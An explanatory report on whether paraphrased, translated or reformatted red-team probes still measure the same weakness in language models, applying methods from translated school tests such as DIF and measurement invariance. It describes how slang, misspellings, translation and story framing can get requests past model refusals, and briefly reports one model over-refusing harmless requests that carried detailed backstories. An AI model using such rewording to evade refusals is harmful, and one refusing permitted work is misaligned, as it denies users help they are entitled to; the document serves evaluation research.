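# Whether rewritten red-team probes still measure the same weakness in an AI model

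## What a red-team probe measures and what rewriting can change

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developers' help. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, by analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, objects that people apply the term to all kinds of AI testing. A common way to red-team a language model is to send it a request that it ought to refuse and check whether it refuses.

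Good red-team probes take effort to write, so testers reuse them. They paraphrase or translate them, adapt them to another product or kind of harm, turn them into multiple-choice questions, or present them as pictures or speech. The new results are comparable to the earlier ones only if the rewritten probe still tests the same weakness, and the final score does not show whether it does.

### Probes, judges and success rates

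A probe is a single request in a red-team test. A mild, invented example is "Write a glowing review of the Bluebell Café that I can post as a customer. I have never eaten there." A model passes if it declines or offers to help with an honest review after a visit, and fails if it writes the review, because that helps the user deceive future customers.

A judge decides which of these happened. The judge can be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or a second AI model with written instructions. The attack success rate is the share of probes that the judge decides drew an unsafe response. If a tester sends 40 requests for fake reviews and the judge marks 12 answers as unsafe, the rate is 30%. For the developer, the same number is a failure rate.

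The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the answer contains no refusal, but a human reader may decide that it could not plausibly harm anyone. The researchers also ran eight judges on identical answers. For the 520 answers from one model, Llama-3, the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's rate was 5.0%.

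Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found a far wider spread when they swapped scoring methods among five safety benchmarks, which are standard collections of probes. When thirteen models answered one benchmark's prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer marked about 12% of them unsafe. An attack success rate therefore depends on the scorer as well as the model and the probes.

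### Why testers rewrite probes

The most obvious reason to rewrite a probe is to test a model in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) that safety training rarely takes place outside English, but attackers use other languages too. According to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the developer xAI wrote requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into languages including Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and had another model grade the answers. It then repeated the test with added "jailbreaks", text designed to get a model past its refusals. xAI used the same refusal test again, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

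A new product can require new probes too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) gives the example of a bank's chatbot, which needs probes about banking and finance. A tester who already has a good set of general requests may adapt them to that setting instead of writing new ones.

Probes can also become less useful once they are public. A developer may train on a public probe, knowingly or not, and the model may then refuse that probe without being any safer elsewhere. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the official prompts of its AILuminate benchmark confidential and holds others in reserve, according to *AILuminate* (2025). Translating a leaked test may not solve the problem. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four models were exposed to translated items from a general knowledge test, and all four then scored higher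 on the English original.

Another problem is that probes wear out as models improve, until nearly every model passes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.64% of plainly harmful requests. To make a harder test, Anthropic generated new requests and rewrote them to make the bad intent less explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card describes another approach, a new test set based on difficult cases from real use.

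Finally, some testers rewrite a probe to study how wording affects the model's response. If a model refuses a request in formal English but complies when it is in slang, testing only the formal version would miss that weakness. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and appeals to authority.

### What each kind of rewriting changes

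A paraphrase of the café probe might be: "I need a rave write-up of the Bluebell Café to put online as a diner, though I've never been." This makes the same request in new words. Without the last four words, though, it would be an ordinary request from a restaurant customer, and a model that helped would have done nothing wrong. Rewritten probes therefore need a separate check for intent preservation, which means that they still ask for the same harmful thing. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), researchers made paraphrases by using Google Translate to translate requests into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. They accepted the first result whose similarity to the original was between 0.30 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Because this score compares letters, they also had a model compare the intent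 of each rewrite with that of the original.

Paraphrasing changes some probes more than others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that a paraphrase of a short, direct request mostly restates it. But many jailbreaks place the request within a story or role-play and rely on that framing to get the model to comply. Rewording the framing can make the attack fail even though the harmful request remains intact.

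In Spanish the café probe becomes "Escribe una reseña entusiasta del Bluebell Café para que yo la publique como cliente. Nunca he comido allí." The translation is accurate, but the English name sounds odd in Spanish. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) warn that English names in translated prompts produce mixed-language input and make the test less effective. They advise testers to adapt names, places and literary references to the culture. A café in Seville would read more naturally, but each such adaptation adds another difference between the versions.

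Changing the setting or the target visibly changes the request. The tester might ask for a glowing review of a dentist, where a false review could mislead people about their health. Or the tester might send the café request to a travel site's assistant that can post reviews itself, so an assistant that complies would publish the false review as well as write it. Asking for a damning review of a rival café adds harm to that business.

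Changing a probe's answer format can change the task even when the scenario stays the same. For example, a direct request for a fake review could become a multiple-choice question: "A user who has never eaten at the Bluebell Café wants a glowing customer review. Should the assistant (A) write it or (B) decline?" The model now has to say what an assistant should do instead of responding to the request itself. It may pick B and still write the review when a user asks for one.

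To change the modality, the tester photographs a handwritten note of the café request and adds "Please do what this note asks", or reads the request aloud. The model then has to decipher handwriting or recognise speech before it can refuse. MLCommons has extended its benchmark to other languages and to images. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese and a jailbreak test that combines text with images.

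### Three meanings of "the same probe"

Calling a rewritten probe equivalent to the original can mean that it asks for the same thing, that it is equally hard for models to resist, or that it exposes the same weakness. These claims need different evidence. A bilingual reader can check whether a translated probe asks for the same thing without running a model, but measuring difficulty requires model responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, treats an attack as an exam question that a model answers correctly by resisting, so a hard probe is one that only the most robust models withstand. To learn whether two probes expose the same weakness, a tester has to look at which models fail each one and why.

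One claim can be true without the others. The café request means the same thing spoken as written, but the spoken version may get past a model that developers trained mostly on text. The dentist request means something different but may still expose the same tendency to write fake reviews. Benchmarks depend on different requests exposing the same weakness, because they combine the results into one score.

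Suppose four models receive the café request 20 times in each of three versions. The invented figures below show the number of unsafe answers.

| Model | Written English | Written Spanish | Spoken English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 19 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Failure rate across all models | 42.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% |

The rows for individual models suggest that the spoken version is a better substitute for the written English one than the Spanish version is, although a tester going by the bottom row alone would accept the Spanish version and reject the spoken one. Models A and B usually write the fake review when the request is in written English, and C and D usually do so when it is in Spanish. A tester who used only the Spanish version would therefore pass model A, which writes the review 16 times out of 20 in English. Speech makes every model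 fail more often and leaves their order unchanged. This would be expected if speech made the same weakness easier to trigger, though four models in the same order are thin evidence.

Anthropic's tests of harmless requests, where a refusal is the failure, came close to such a reversal. On the ordinary English set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.37%. Anthropic built a harder set by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing. One question about unconscious bias, for example, was framed as coming from a psychology student working on a thesis. On this set, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. Anthropic traced the difference to Sonnet 4.5's tendency to treat a detailed backstory as a sign of false legitimacy, so the rewritten requests tested suspicion of backstories as well as excessive caution about sensitive topics. The underlying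 questions also differed between the two sets, so the rewriting may not explain the whole reversal.

Psychologists call the attribute that a test is meant to measure a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which a tape measure gives directly, whereas a tester can only infer a construct from responses. For the café probe, the construct might be a model's tendency to refuse requests for deception, and the model's estimated position on that scale is its refusal ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring faults that undermine claims about what they measure. Rewriting can add another fault, because a translated test may draw on a different mixture of abilities from one that native speakers wrote, as *Gold vs. Translation*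 (2026) argues.

Measurement invariance means that test-takers who are equal on the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to or version they take. Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of invariance in a single question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, another chapter of the textbook, explains DIF in terms of whether a model's response would have been different if the model had belonged to another group but had the same ability. The same reasoning applies to versions. If models of equal refusal ability decline the café request in English and grant it in Spanish, while the other probes work the same way in both languages, the café probe shows DIF. This result doesn't identify the cause. A translator may have lost the sentence about never having eaten there, or models may really be more lenient about fake reviews in Spanish.

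### Why a failure rate changes

If the failure rate on a set of probes rises from 20% to 35% after translation, and the set is large enough to rule out chance, the models may actually be less safe in the new language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the failure rate of a model called Olmo on one set of harmful requests went from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. Even within one language, the direction of the change depended on the model. A bad translation that made every request easier to grant could not produce that pattern by itself. A real gap may also come from the filters that a company puts around the model, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

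The request may have changed instead. In Vij and colleagues' Cantonese test, translators wrote the test for Hong Kong, but evaluators assessed it in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One probe about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Canadian copyright in Eliot's work had already expired, so even a perfect translation of the probe would no longer have tested a violation.

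A rewrite that changes the meaning of a request can also mislead the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the judge assesses each response against the original prompt, even when the model saw a transformed one. If a paraphrase of the café probe drops the user's admission that they never ate there, the model may write a review that is a reasonable response to the prompt it saw, and the judge may still record a failure.

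Misunderstanding usually lowers the rate. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that reproduced song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, where it seemed safer only because it could not write fluent lyrics. Vij and colleagues saw a related problem in Telugu, where a model answered a question about whether a named man was someone's biological parent with incoherent text about a film star. They gave their annotators a separate "not applicable" label for such cases.

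Misunderstanding can also hide a real gap between languages. Suppose a model understands all 100 harmful requests in English and grants 30. In another language, it understands only 60 and grants half of those. The overall failure rate is 30% in both languages, but among the requests the model understands, the rate is 30% in English and 50% in the other language.

Judging errors can produce a gap between languages where none exists. Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge and human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, against no more than 5% in four of the ten languages, including English. If most of the disagreements in a language are in the same direction, the judge alone can create a sizeable difference from English. The Stanford AIMS Lab treats unequal judge error across models as a failure of measurement invariance, and the same reasoning applies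 across languages. Rewording the judge's own prompt can also change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), researchers gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, and the harmful-response rate of the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports unsafe responses to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages, counting only probes that the model could attempt in all six. When the researchers kept only prompts on which two translation systems agreed reasonably well, the rate in each language moved by at most 2.4 points, so translation noise is unlikely to explain the gap. They did not run a similar check on the judge, a small safety classifier, so some of the 35 responses may have been harmless.

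## Translated school and admissions tests, where equivalence was first checked

When students who take an exam in one language score lower than students who take it in another, they may know less, or they may have had a harder exam. Testing organisations have had to tell these two explanations apart for decades, because university places and international rankings depend on the answer. Much of what they learned about translating tests and checking the results also applies to red-team probes.

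### Translating a test and adapting it

The main professional standard is the *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), from the International Test Commission, an association of psychological societies, test publishers and researchers. The commission uses "translation" for choosing the words in the new language and "adaptation" for everything needed to make the test work there. Adaptation starts with asking whether the test can measure the same construct in the new population. It also includes choosing translators, replacing unsuitable content, trying out the new version and analysing the answers.

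Four of the 18 guidelines cover confirming that the adapted test works. One calls for statistical evidence of construct, method and item equivalence in every population that will take the test, so a good translator's approval is not enough.

He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, point out that a close translation best allows researchers to compare scores, but may suit the new culture badly. A test written from scratch for that culture may suit it best, but its scores can't be compared numerically with the original's. Moving the café probe from an English-speaking town to Seville is a small step towards writing a new test.

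### Construct, method and item bias

The commission's three kinds of equivalence correspond to three kinds of bias. *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) calls a comparison biased if differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the construct.

Construct bias occurs when the concept a test is meant to measure differs between groups. One example is filial piety, the behaviour expected of a good son or daughter. In China this includes being ready to support one's parents financially in old age, which is only marginal to the Western concept. A Western questionnaire would leave out part of the Chinese concept, and a Chinese one would ask Western respondents about behaviour that has little to do with their own concept. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest comparing only the behaviours that both cultures include, and acknowledging that the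 measure is incomplete for one of them.

Method bias comes from the way researchers run the test or choose the people who take it. In a 1971 experiment, Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better at sorting photographs of the same models. In another experiment, British children were better at copying a pattern with pencil and paper, and Zambian children were better at copying it in iron wire, which many Zambian boys used to make toys. A researcher who had used only pencil and paper might have concluded that the British children were better at reproducing patterns.

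Item bias, also called DIF, affects single questions. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example "What is the capital of Poland?", which is a fair test of who knows that fact but, as a measure of general geographical knowledge, favours pupils in central Europe over equally knowledgeable pupils in Australia. Wording can also cause item bias. The statement "I feel blue" in a mood questionnaire, as He and van de Vijver note, may have no equivalent in another language.

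Method bias is harder to detect from the answers because it often affects every question at once. If unfamiliar photographs make all the questions harder by the same amount, no single question stands out, and the group looks less able.

Whether a test is biased also depends on which groups are compared. Van de Vijver and Tanzer note that a test may be biased when researchers compare Germans with Japanese people but unbiased when they compare Germans with Danes. A set of probes that measures the same weakness in English and Spanish may therefore not measure it in Telugu.

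Even a biased test can support some comparisons. The Celsius and Kelvin scales have different zero points, but a rise of five degrees is the same on both. If a translation lowers every taker's score by the same unknown amount, researchers can't compare the two groups' averages, but they can compare differences within each group. The invented spoken version of the café request had a nearly constant effect, drawing three to five more unsafe answers out of 20 from every model than the written version.

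### Hebrew questions in Russian

Applicants to Israeli universities could take the entrance test in Hebrew or in a Russian translation. Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci (1999), in *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, compared the two groups' answers to the verbal questions, which included analogies, sentence completions, logic and reading comprehension. After matching applicants on overall performance, they found that 34% of the questions still worked differently in the two languages. The share was higher for analogies (65%) and sentence completions (45%), both of which are short questions where a great deal can depend on one word.

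A panel of translators suggested four main causes:

- **Word difficulty:** a rare Hebrew word may have only a common Russian equivalent, which makes an analogy easier.
- **Item format:** Russian grammar may force the translator to rearrange a sentence or move the gap that the applicant has to fill.
- **Cultural relevance:** one group may know the subject of the question better.
- **Content:** the translation may change what the question means.

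Only a change in content is plainly a translation error. The other three can affect a question that a bilingual reader would consider accurate.

Allalouf's follow-up study, *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, had a panel rewrite 37 of the problem items to remove the suspected causes of DIF, and applicants then took the new versions. DIF fell in 27 items, 12 significantly, and rose in eight, two significantly. Some of the smaller improvements may be chance, since items chosen for extreme results tend to look less extreme the next time. So specialists who knew which items were faulty, and had an explanation for each, clearly improved about a third of them.

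### PISA's safeguards and what they achieved

PISA is an international study of 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries* (Grisay, de Jong and colleagues, 2007) describes how its organisers handled the 2006 round, which required 77 national versions in 42 languages.

The organisers prepare the test in both English and French. They recommend that each country translate it twice, once from each source, and then reconcile the two drafts. Translators receive notes on likely problems and, for reading questions, on the objective of each item. Specially trained professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, then check every national version against the sources. They check it again when the booklets are ready to print. Meanwhile, a committee in each country looks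 for conflicts with the national curriculum.

After that, students take the test in a field trial. The organisers send each country a list of "dodgy" items that produced odd results there, and the country corrects an item if it finds a plausible explanation for those results. It is too late to correct an item that produces odd results in the main study, but the organisers may drop it from the analysis.

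Grisay and colleagues used the 2006 field trial to see how well all this had worked. They had 70 data sets, one for each language used in each country, covering 201 science items. For each set, they estimated how hard every item was compared with the others. They then used a computer to group the versions with the most similar patterns of difficulty.

The groups largely followed language. Most of the German versions were grouped together, as were most of the English, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic ones. Geography mattered too. Finnish is unrelated to German or Swedish, but the Finnish version was grouped with the German and Scandinavian ones, and Israel's Hebrew and Arabic versions were in the same group. In Qatar, by contrast, the English version was far from the Arabic one.

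This grouping shows that the PISA versions differ, but not by how much. The researchers therefore ran a factor analysis, which looks for patterns of easy and hard items that many versions share. The first factor, a single pattern common to all 70 versions, accounted for 79.2% of the variance in item difficulty, and the next accounted for only 2.7%.

Both results can hold because a small but consistent difference is enough to sort versions into groups. Suppose that in two English-speaking countries 90%, 75%, 55% and 30% of students answer four questions correctly, while in two German-speaking countries the figures are 90%, 68%, 60% and 30%. A computer would separate the two languages perfectly. Yet the order of difficulty is the same in both, and the two sets of figures have a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

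The shared pattern is limited evidence because it reflects only the items' relative difficulty. It would look the same if a translation made every item harder by the same amount. It also fitted some versions much better than others. After allowing for chance, Grisay and colleagues could not explain 43% of the variance in the Tunisian and Azerbaijani versions. They estimated that bias would average at least 33% of the variance in item difficulty if Tunisia were compared with the three other Arabic-speaking countries in the study, against 11% in a comparison of the German-speaking countries.

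Translation errors do not seem to be the main reason. The best single predictor of unexplained variance was whether the language belonged to the Indo-European family, which includes most European languages. The number of serious errors the checkers found and how well the curriculum covered the test together explained only about 2% more. But the error count is a weak measure, because countries had corrected most of these errors before the trial.

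Marking may have contributed. Grisay and colleagues expected multiple-choice questions to be less comparable across countries than open-ended ones, because students in some countries are less used to them. But the shared pattern accounted for more of the variance in multiple-choice items (81%) than in open-ended ones (75%). The researchers suspected that the people marking the open-ended answers had contributed to this difference. They measured agreement between markers in the same country, but that could not show whether all of those markers were too lenient. Agreement between judges of AI responses has the same limitation.

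A stricter analysis of another international study, TIMSS, was less reassuring. According to Grisay and colleagues, Ercikan and Koh tested whether the English and French versions of its eight booklets met a full model of measurement equivalence in mathematics and in science. Between England and France, three booklets met it in mathematics and one in science. Between the United States and France, none met it in either subject.

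### Back-translation and its blind spot

Back-translation is a popular check on a translated test. One translator translates the test into the new language, another translates it back, and reviewers compare the result with the original. The method appeals to researchers who cannot read the new language, because they can compare the two versions in their own.

*Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) explains the weakness of back-translation. The reviewers never examine the version that students will take, and a skilled second translator may repair the first one's mistakes. One example is a question about whether a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live in the mountains, the woods, the sea or the desert. In Swedish, "webbed feet" became "swimming feet", which gives away the answer.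 A competent translator might well turn that back into "webbed feet", the natural English term, and the reviewers would then see two identical questions.

Back-translation can also encourage stilted translations. A translator who expects the check may stay close to the original wording, because a literal version is more likely to match the original when translated back.

Gierl and colleagues had two translators work independently, since two people are less likely to make the same repair. The translators reviewed mathematics and social studies tests for sixth-graders in a Canadian province. For each subject, 2,200 students had answered in English and 2,200 in French. Statistical checks flagged seven of the 50 mathematics items and 26 of the 49 social studies items for differential item functioning (DIF). The translators found a translation difference in only two of the seven and six of the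 26, even though they saw the statistical results before settling their ratings.

One of the eight was a mathematics question about a period from morning to afternoon. The English version used AM and PM, while the French version used the 24-hour clock, which made the time difference more obvious and two of the four answers plainly wrong. Each clock is normal in its own language, so keeping AM and PM in French would have made the question less natural.

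The other 25 flagged items are harder to explain. The French social studies test was 803 words longer, which may have slowed students down. The students in the French group were also in immersion programmes, and French was not their first language. DIF can also reflect a real difference in what two groups know about a topic, which Gierl and colleagues call item impact to distinguish it from bias. Reviewing the wording alone would not reveal these causes.

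### Item cloning, the nearest precedent for paraphrased probes

Exam boards reuse questions for much the same reasons as red-teamers do. New questions are expensive, at $1,500 to $2,500 each by one estimate, and old ones leak. Some boards therefore use item cloning, in which software produces many versions of a question from one template by changing details such as a patient's age. Test designers must then distinguish "incidental" details, which should not affect the difficulty when changed, from "radical" ones, which alter the difficulty or content.

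Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, tested this with 2,218 final-year students at 12 UK medical schools. They used software to generate four clones of each of 50 existing exam questions, then divided the clones among four exam papers. They later dropped four questions as faulty, including one whose clones had more than one correct answer.

For 21 of the remaining 46 questions, the share of students who answered correctly differed by at least 15 percentage points between the easiest and hardest clone. In a question about kidney stones, the share ranged from 30% to 60%. Versions seemed to be easier when they described the pain as running from "loin to groin", the textbook phrase for the condition. In a question about a lung disease, students did worse when the patient had "lost 2 kg in weight" than when the patient's weight was steady. The loss was too small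 to matter medically, but more students ordered a scan that would be appropriate for suspected cancer.

Experts did not foresee differences this large. Separate panels estimated how a barely competent student would do on each clone, and their estimates for the kidney-stone question ranged only from 52% to 60%. The researchers attribute this to students relying on familiar key phrases, while experienced doctors recognise a condition however someone describes it. Experts asked to certify that paraphrased red-team probes are equally difficult may miss differences in the same way.

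The study cannot establish how much of the variation came from the clones, because each school used only one paper and the papers shared no questions for comparing the groups' ability. Average scores on the four papers ranged from 55% to 65%, so differences between schools could account for much of a 15-point gap but are less likely to explain a 30-point gap.

Other evidence is more favourable to cloning. In *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty in automatic item generation*, Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019) analysed over 300 question templates from four university science and engineering courses. In most cases, the details that the software filled in had no significant effect on difficulty. This does not show that the versions were equally hard, but it suggests that large differences are not inevitable. The two results may differ because changing a number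 in a calculation often leaves the method of solution the same, whereas changing how a patient describes pain alters the evidence for the diagnosis. Similarly, paraphrasing a probe may make its harmful intent easier or harder to notice.

### What testers can borrow for probes

PISA's translation procedure transfers to probes almost unchanged, because it deals with texts and translators. Two people can translate a probe separately and reconcile their drafts, and a native speaker can check the result. A note on the probe's objective would be especially useful. With one, translators of the café request would know to keep the user's admission of never having eaten there. Local experts could fill the role of PISA's national committees, and might have caught the copyright problem in Vij and colleagues' Cantonese test. Probes can also be field-tested, and would need retesting after repairs, since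 eight of Allalouf's 37 revised items got worse.

Testers of AI models have an advantage because the same model can answer every version of a probe in separate conversations, with no memory of the others. Hebrew and Russian speakers are different people with different schooling, and Westacott and colleagues could not separate the effect of the clones from the effect of the schools. Using one model removes differences between groups of test-takers, but it does not show whether a gap between versions is bias. A student presumably knows the same amount of mathematics whichever language the exam is in, but a model's tendency to refuse may really change with the language, and a safety test should detect that.

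Large numbers of test-takers are harder for AI safety testers to find. In Germany, about 1,400 students took each booklet in PISA's field trial, while a safety tester may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Asking one model the same question 1,400 times gives a precise result for that model but does not add test-takers.

Probes also lack an answer key, so a judge has to assess the model's free-text responses. Multiple-choice exams avoid this because the correct option is the same in every language. PISA's open-ended questions also need judging, and its organisers check the marking partly by having independent markers re-mark some of the answers from each country.

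Exam translators work with questions that students are trying to answer correctly, so they did not have to preserve an attack. A jailbreak may depend on a quirk in its wording. If a request gets past a model because of its English misspellings, a translator working into Chinese characters has no equivalent misspelling and must invent a different trick.

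## How to test whether two versions of a probe behave alike

A translator who replaces an English misspelling with a different trick can't tell by reading it whether the new probe works as well as the old one. To find out, the translator needs responses from models and a definition of what it means for two versions to behave alike.

### Measurement invariance and its levels

The usual formal definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh:

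F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is a test-taker's responses, F is the distribution of those responses, w is the test-taker's standing on the construct, and v is the test-taker's group. The equation means that once w is known, also knowing v does not improve a prediction of the responses. For probes, v can be the version of the probe that a model receives.

The definition covers the whole distribution of scores as well as the average. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 40 original probes on every run, and also averages 30 refusals on the rewritten probes, but with a range of 22 to 38 across runs. If the pass mark is 28, the model always passes the original test but sometimes fails the rewritten one. Meredith similarly points out that in hiring, equally qualified applicants have different chances of getting the job if scores vary more in one group than in another.

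Meredith also warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but no longer invariant when researchers divide each sex by age. Similarly, two versions of a probe may behave alike across all models taken together but not among one developer's models.

Researchers usually check invariance in stages, with a simpler model that treats each score as a straight-line function of the construct. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who apply Meredith's definition to AI models, write it in this form:

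score = α + λ × construct + noise

The intercept, α, is the average score of a test-taker at zero on the construct. The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each unit of the construct. Each stage requires more of these features to match.

| Level | What must match in both versions | What testers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which probes go with which construct | The structure of the two tests, but no numbers |
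| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between models that took the same version |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores on one version with those on the other |

As an invented example, suppose a model's score is the number of times it refuses the café request in 20 attempts. The average score is 8 + 3 × ability in English and 5 + 3 × ability in Spanish. The loadings are both 3, so metric invariance holds. Models with abilities of 0 and 2 score 8 and 14 in English and 5 and 11 in Spanish, six points apart in each language. But a model with an ability of 1 scores 11 in English, the same score that the model with an ability of 2 gets in Spanish. Scalar invariance therefore fails, and comparing scores across the two languages would be a mistake. If the Spanish formula were 8 + 1 × ability, the first two models would be only two points apart in Spanish, so even the gaps between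 models would differ between the languages.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*, researchers take these steps in order and typically stop at the first failure. They then examine the loadings and intercepts item by item to find which ones caused the failure.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

A single answer to a probe is either a refusal or not, and a straight line fits such data badly because it eventually predicts probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory (IRT) uses an S-shaped curve instead. In the two-parameter model, which Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, take as their starting point, the probability that a model refuses a probe can be written as:

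P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's refusal ability is θ. The probe's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model refuses it half the time. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of refusal rises with ability around that point, and corresponds to the loading in the straight-line model.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying. The logarithm of the odds is a(θ − b). DIF is a change in this logarithm for models of the same ability. Wallin and Huang write the change as δ + γθ, where δ is a fixed shift and γ is the change in discrimination.

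When γ is zero, the log odds shift by the same amount for every model, which is uniform DIF. When γ is not zero, the shift depends on the model's ability, and the DIF is non-uniform. The invented probes below show both.

| Version of the probe | a | b | Refusals by a weaker model (θ = −1) | Refusals by a stronger model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 | −1 | 50% | 90% |
| Rewritten, uniform DIF | 1.1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
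| Rewritten, non-uniform DIF | 1.65 | −0.33 | 25% | 90% |

In the middle row, the rewrite makes the probe harder for both models to resist. The drop is 25 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, but the shift in log odds is 1.1 for both. A tester who looks only at percentages could mistake this for a change that affects weak models more. In the last row, the change does depend on ability, because the rewrite affects only the weaker model. This might happen if a paraphrase removes alarming words that the weaker model relies on to detect harmful intent, while the stronger model infers what the user wants.

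### Mantel-Haenszel, step by step

A tester never observes θ directly, so the Mantel-Haenszel method uses a score in its place. It sorts test-takers into groups with similar scores and compares the two versions within each group.

Suppose a tester gives 80 models a separate set of probes that nobody has rewritten, then uses their refusals on that set to split them into a low-ability and a high-ability band of 40 models each. Within each band, 20 randomly chosen models get the original café probe and the other 20 get the rewritten one. The invented results match the original and uniform-DIF rows above.

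| Ability band | Version | Refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Original | 10 | 10 |
| Low | Rewritten | 5 | 15 |
| High | Original | 18 | 2 |
| High | Rewritten | 15 | 5 |

The next step is to find the odds ratio in each band. In the low band, the odds of refusing are 10 to 10 on the original and 5 to 15 on the rewrite, so they are three times as high on the original. In the high band they are 18 to 2 and 15 to 5, which again gives a ratio of three. Mantel-Haenszel combines the bands by multiplying the counts diagonally, dividing by the number of models in the band and adding up:

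(10 × 15 / 40 + 18 × 5 / 40) ÷ (10 × 5 / 40 + 2 × 15 / 40) = 6 ÷ 2 = 3.0

An odds ratio of 1 means no DIF. ETS, the American testing company, converts the ratio to a "delta" scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The café probe's delta is about −2.6, and the negative sign means the rewritten version is harder to refuse. ETS's thresholds are absolute values of 1.0 and 1.5, so by size alone this is a large effect.

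The last step is to check whether chance could have produced the difference. If the version made no difference, the 15 refusals in the low band and the 33 in the high band would on average be split evenly between the two versions, giving 7.5 + 16.5 = 24 refusals of the original. The actual number is 28, a gap of 4. The usual test subtracts 0.5 from this gap as a correction for small samples, squares the result and divides by the variance expected by chance, which is about 3.88 here. This gives a chi-square of about 3.15, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

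The rewrite appears to have halved the refusal rate of the weaker models, but the difference is not statistically significant. Without the correction, the chi-square would be 4.12 and the difference would be significant. That the result depends on the correction suggests there is too little data. With twice as many models and the same percentages, the corrected chi-square would be 7.3, and the difference would be significant with or without the correction.

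Mantel-Haenszel can also miss non-uniform DIF. If 15 models in the high band refused the original and 18 refused the rewrite, and the low band stayed the same, the odds ratio would be 3 in the low band and one third in the high band. The combined ratio would be only 1.29 and the chi-square 0.06, although the rewrite had changed behaviour in both bands. Anyone using the method should check each band before trusting the combined figure.

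### Logistic regression and IRT-based tests

Logistic regression can detect this kind of reversal. The tester fits an equation that predicts the log odds of refusal from the matching score, then adds a term for the version, and then a product term, which is the version multiplied by the score. If the version term improves the prediction, that is evidence of uniform DIF. If the product term improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In the original 80-model example, the version term would be −1.1 and the product term zero. In the reversed example, the version would lower the log odds by 1.1 in one band and raise them by 1.1 in the other, and the product term would capture the difference. Logistic regression can also use each model's exact score, so the tester doesn't have to sort models into bands.

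Both methods depend on an accurate matching score. If several of the probes used to compute it behave differently in the two versions, models with the same score may not have the same ability. Wallin and Huang point out that leaving the probe being tested out of the score does not help with faults in the other probes.

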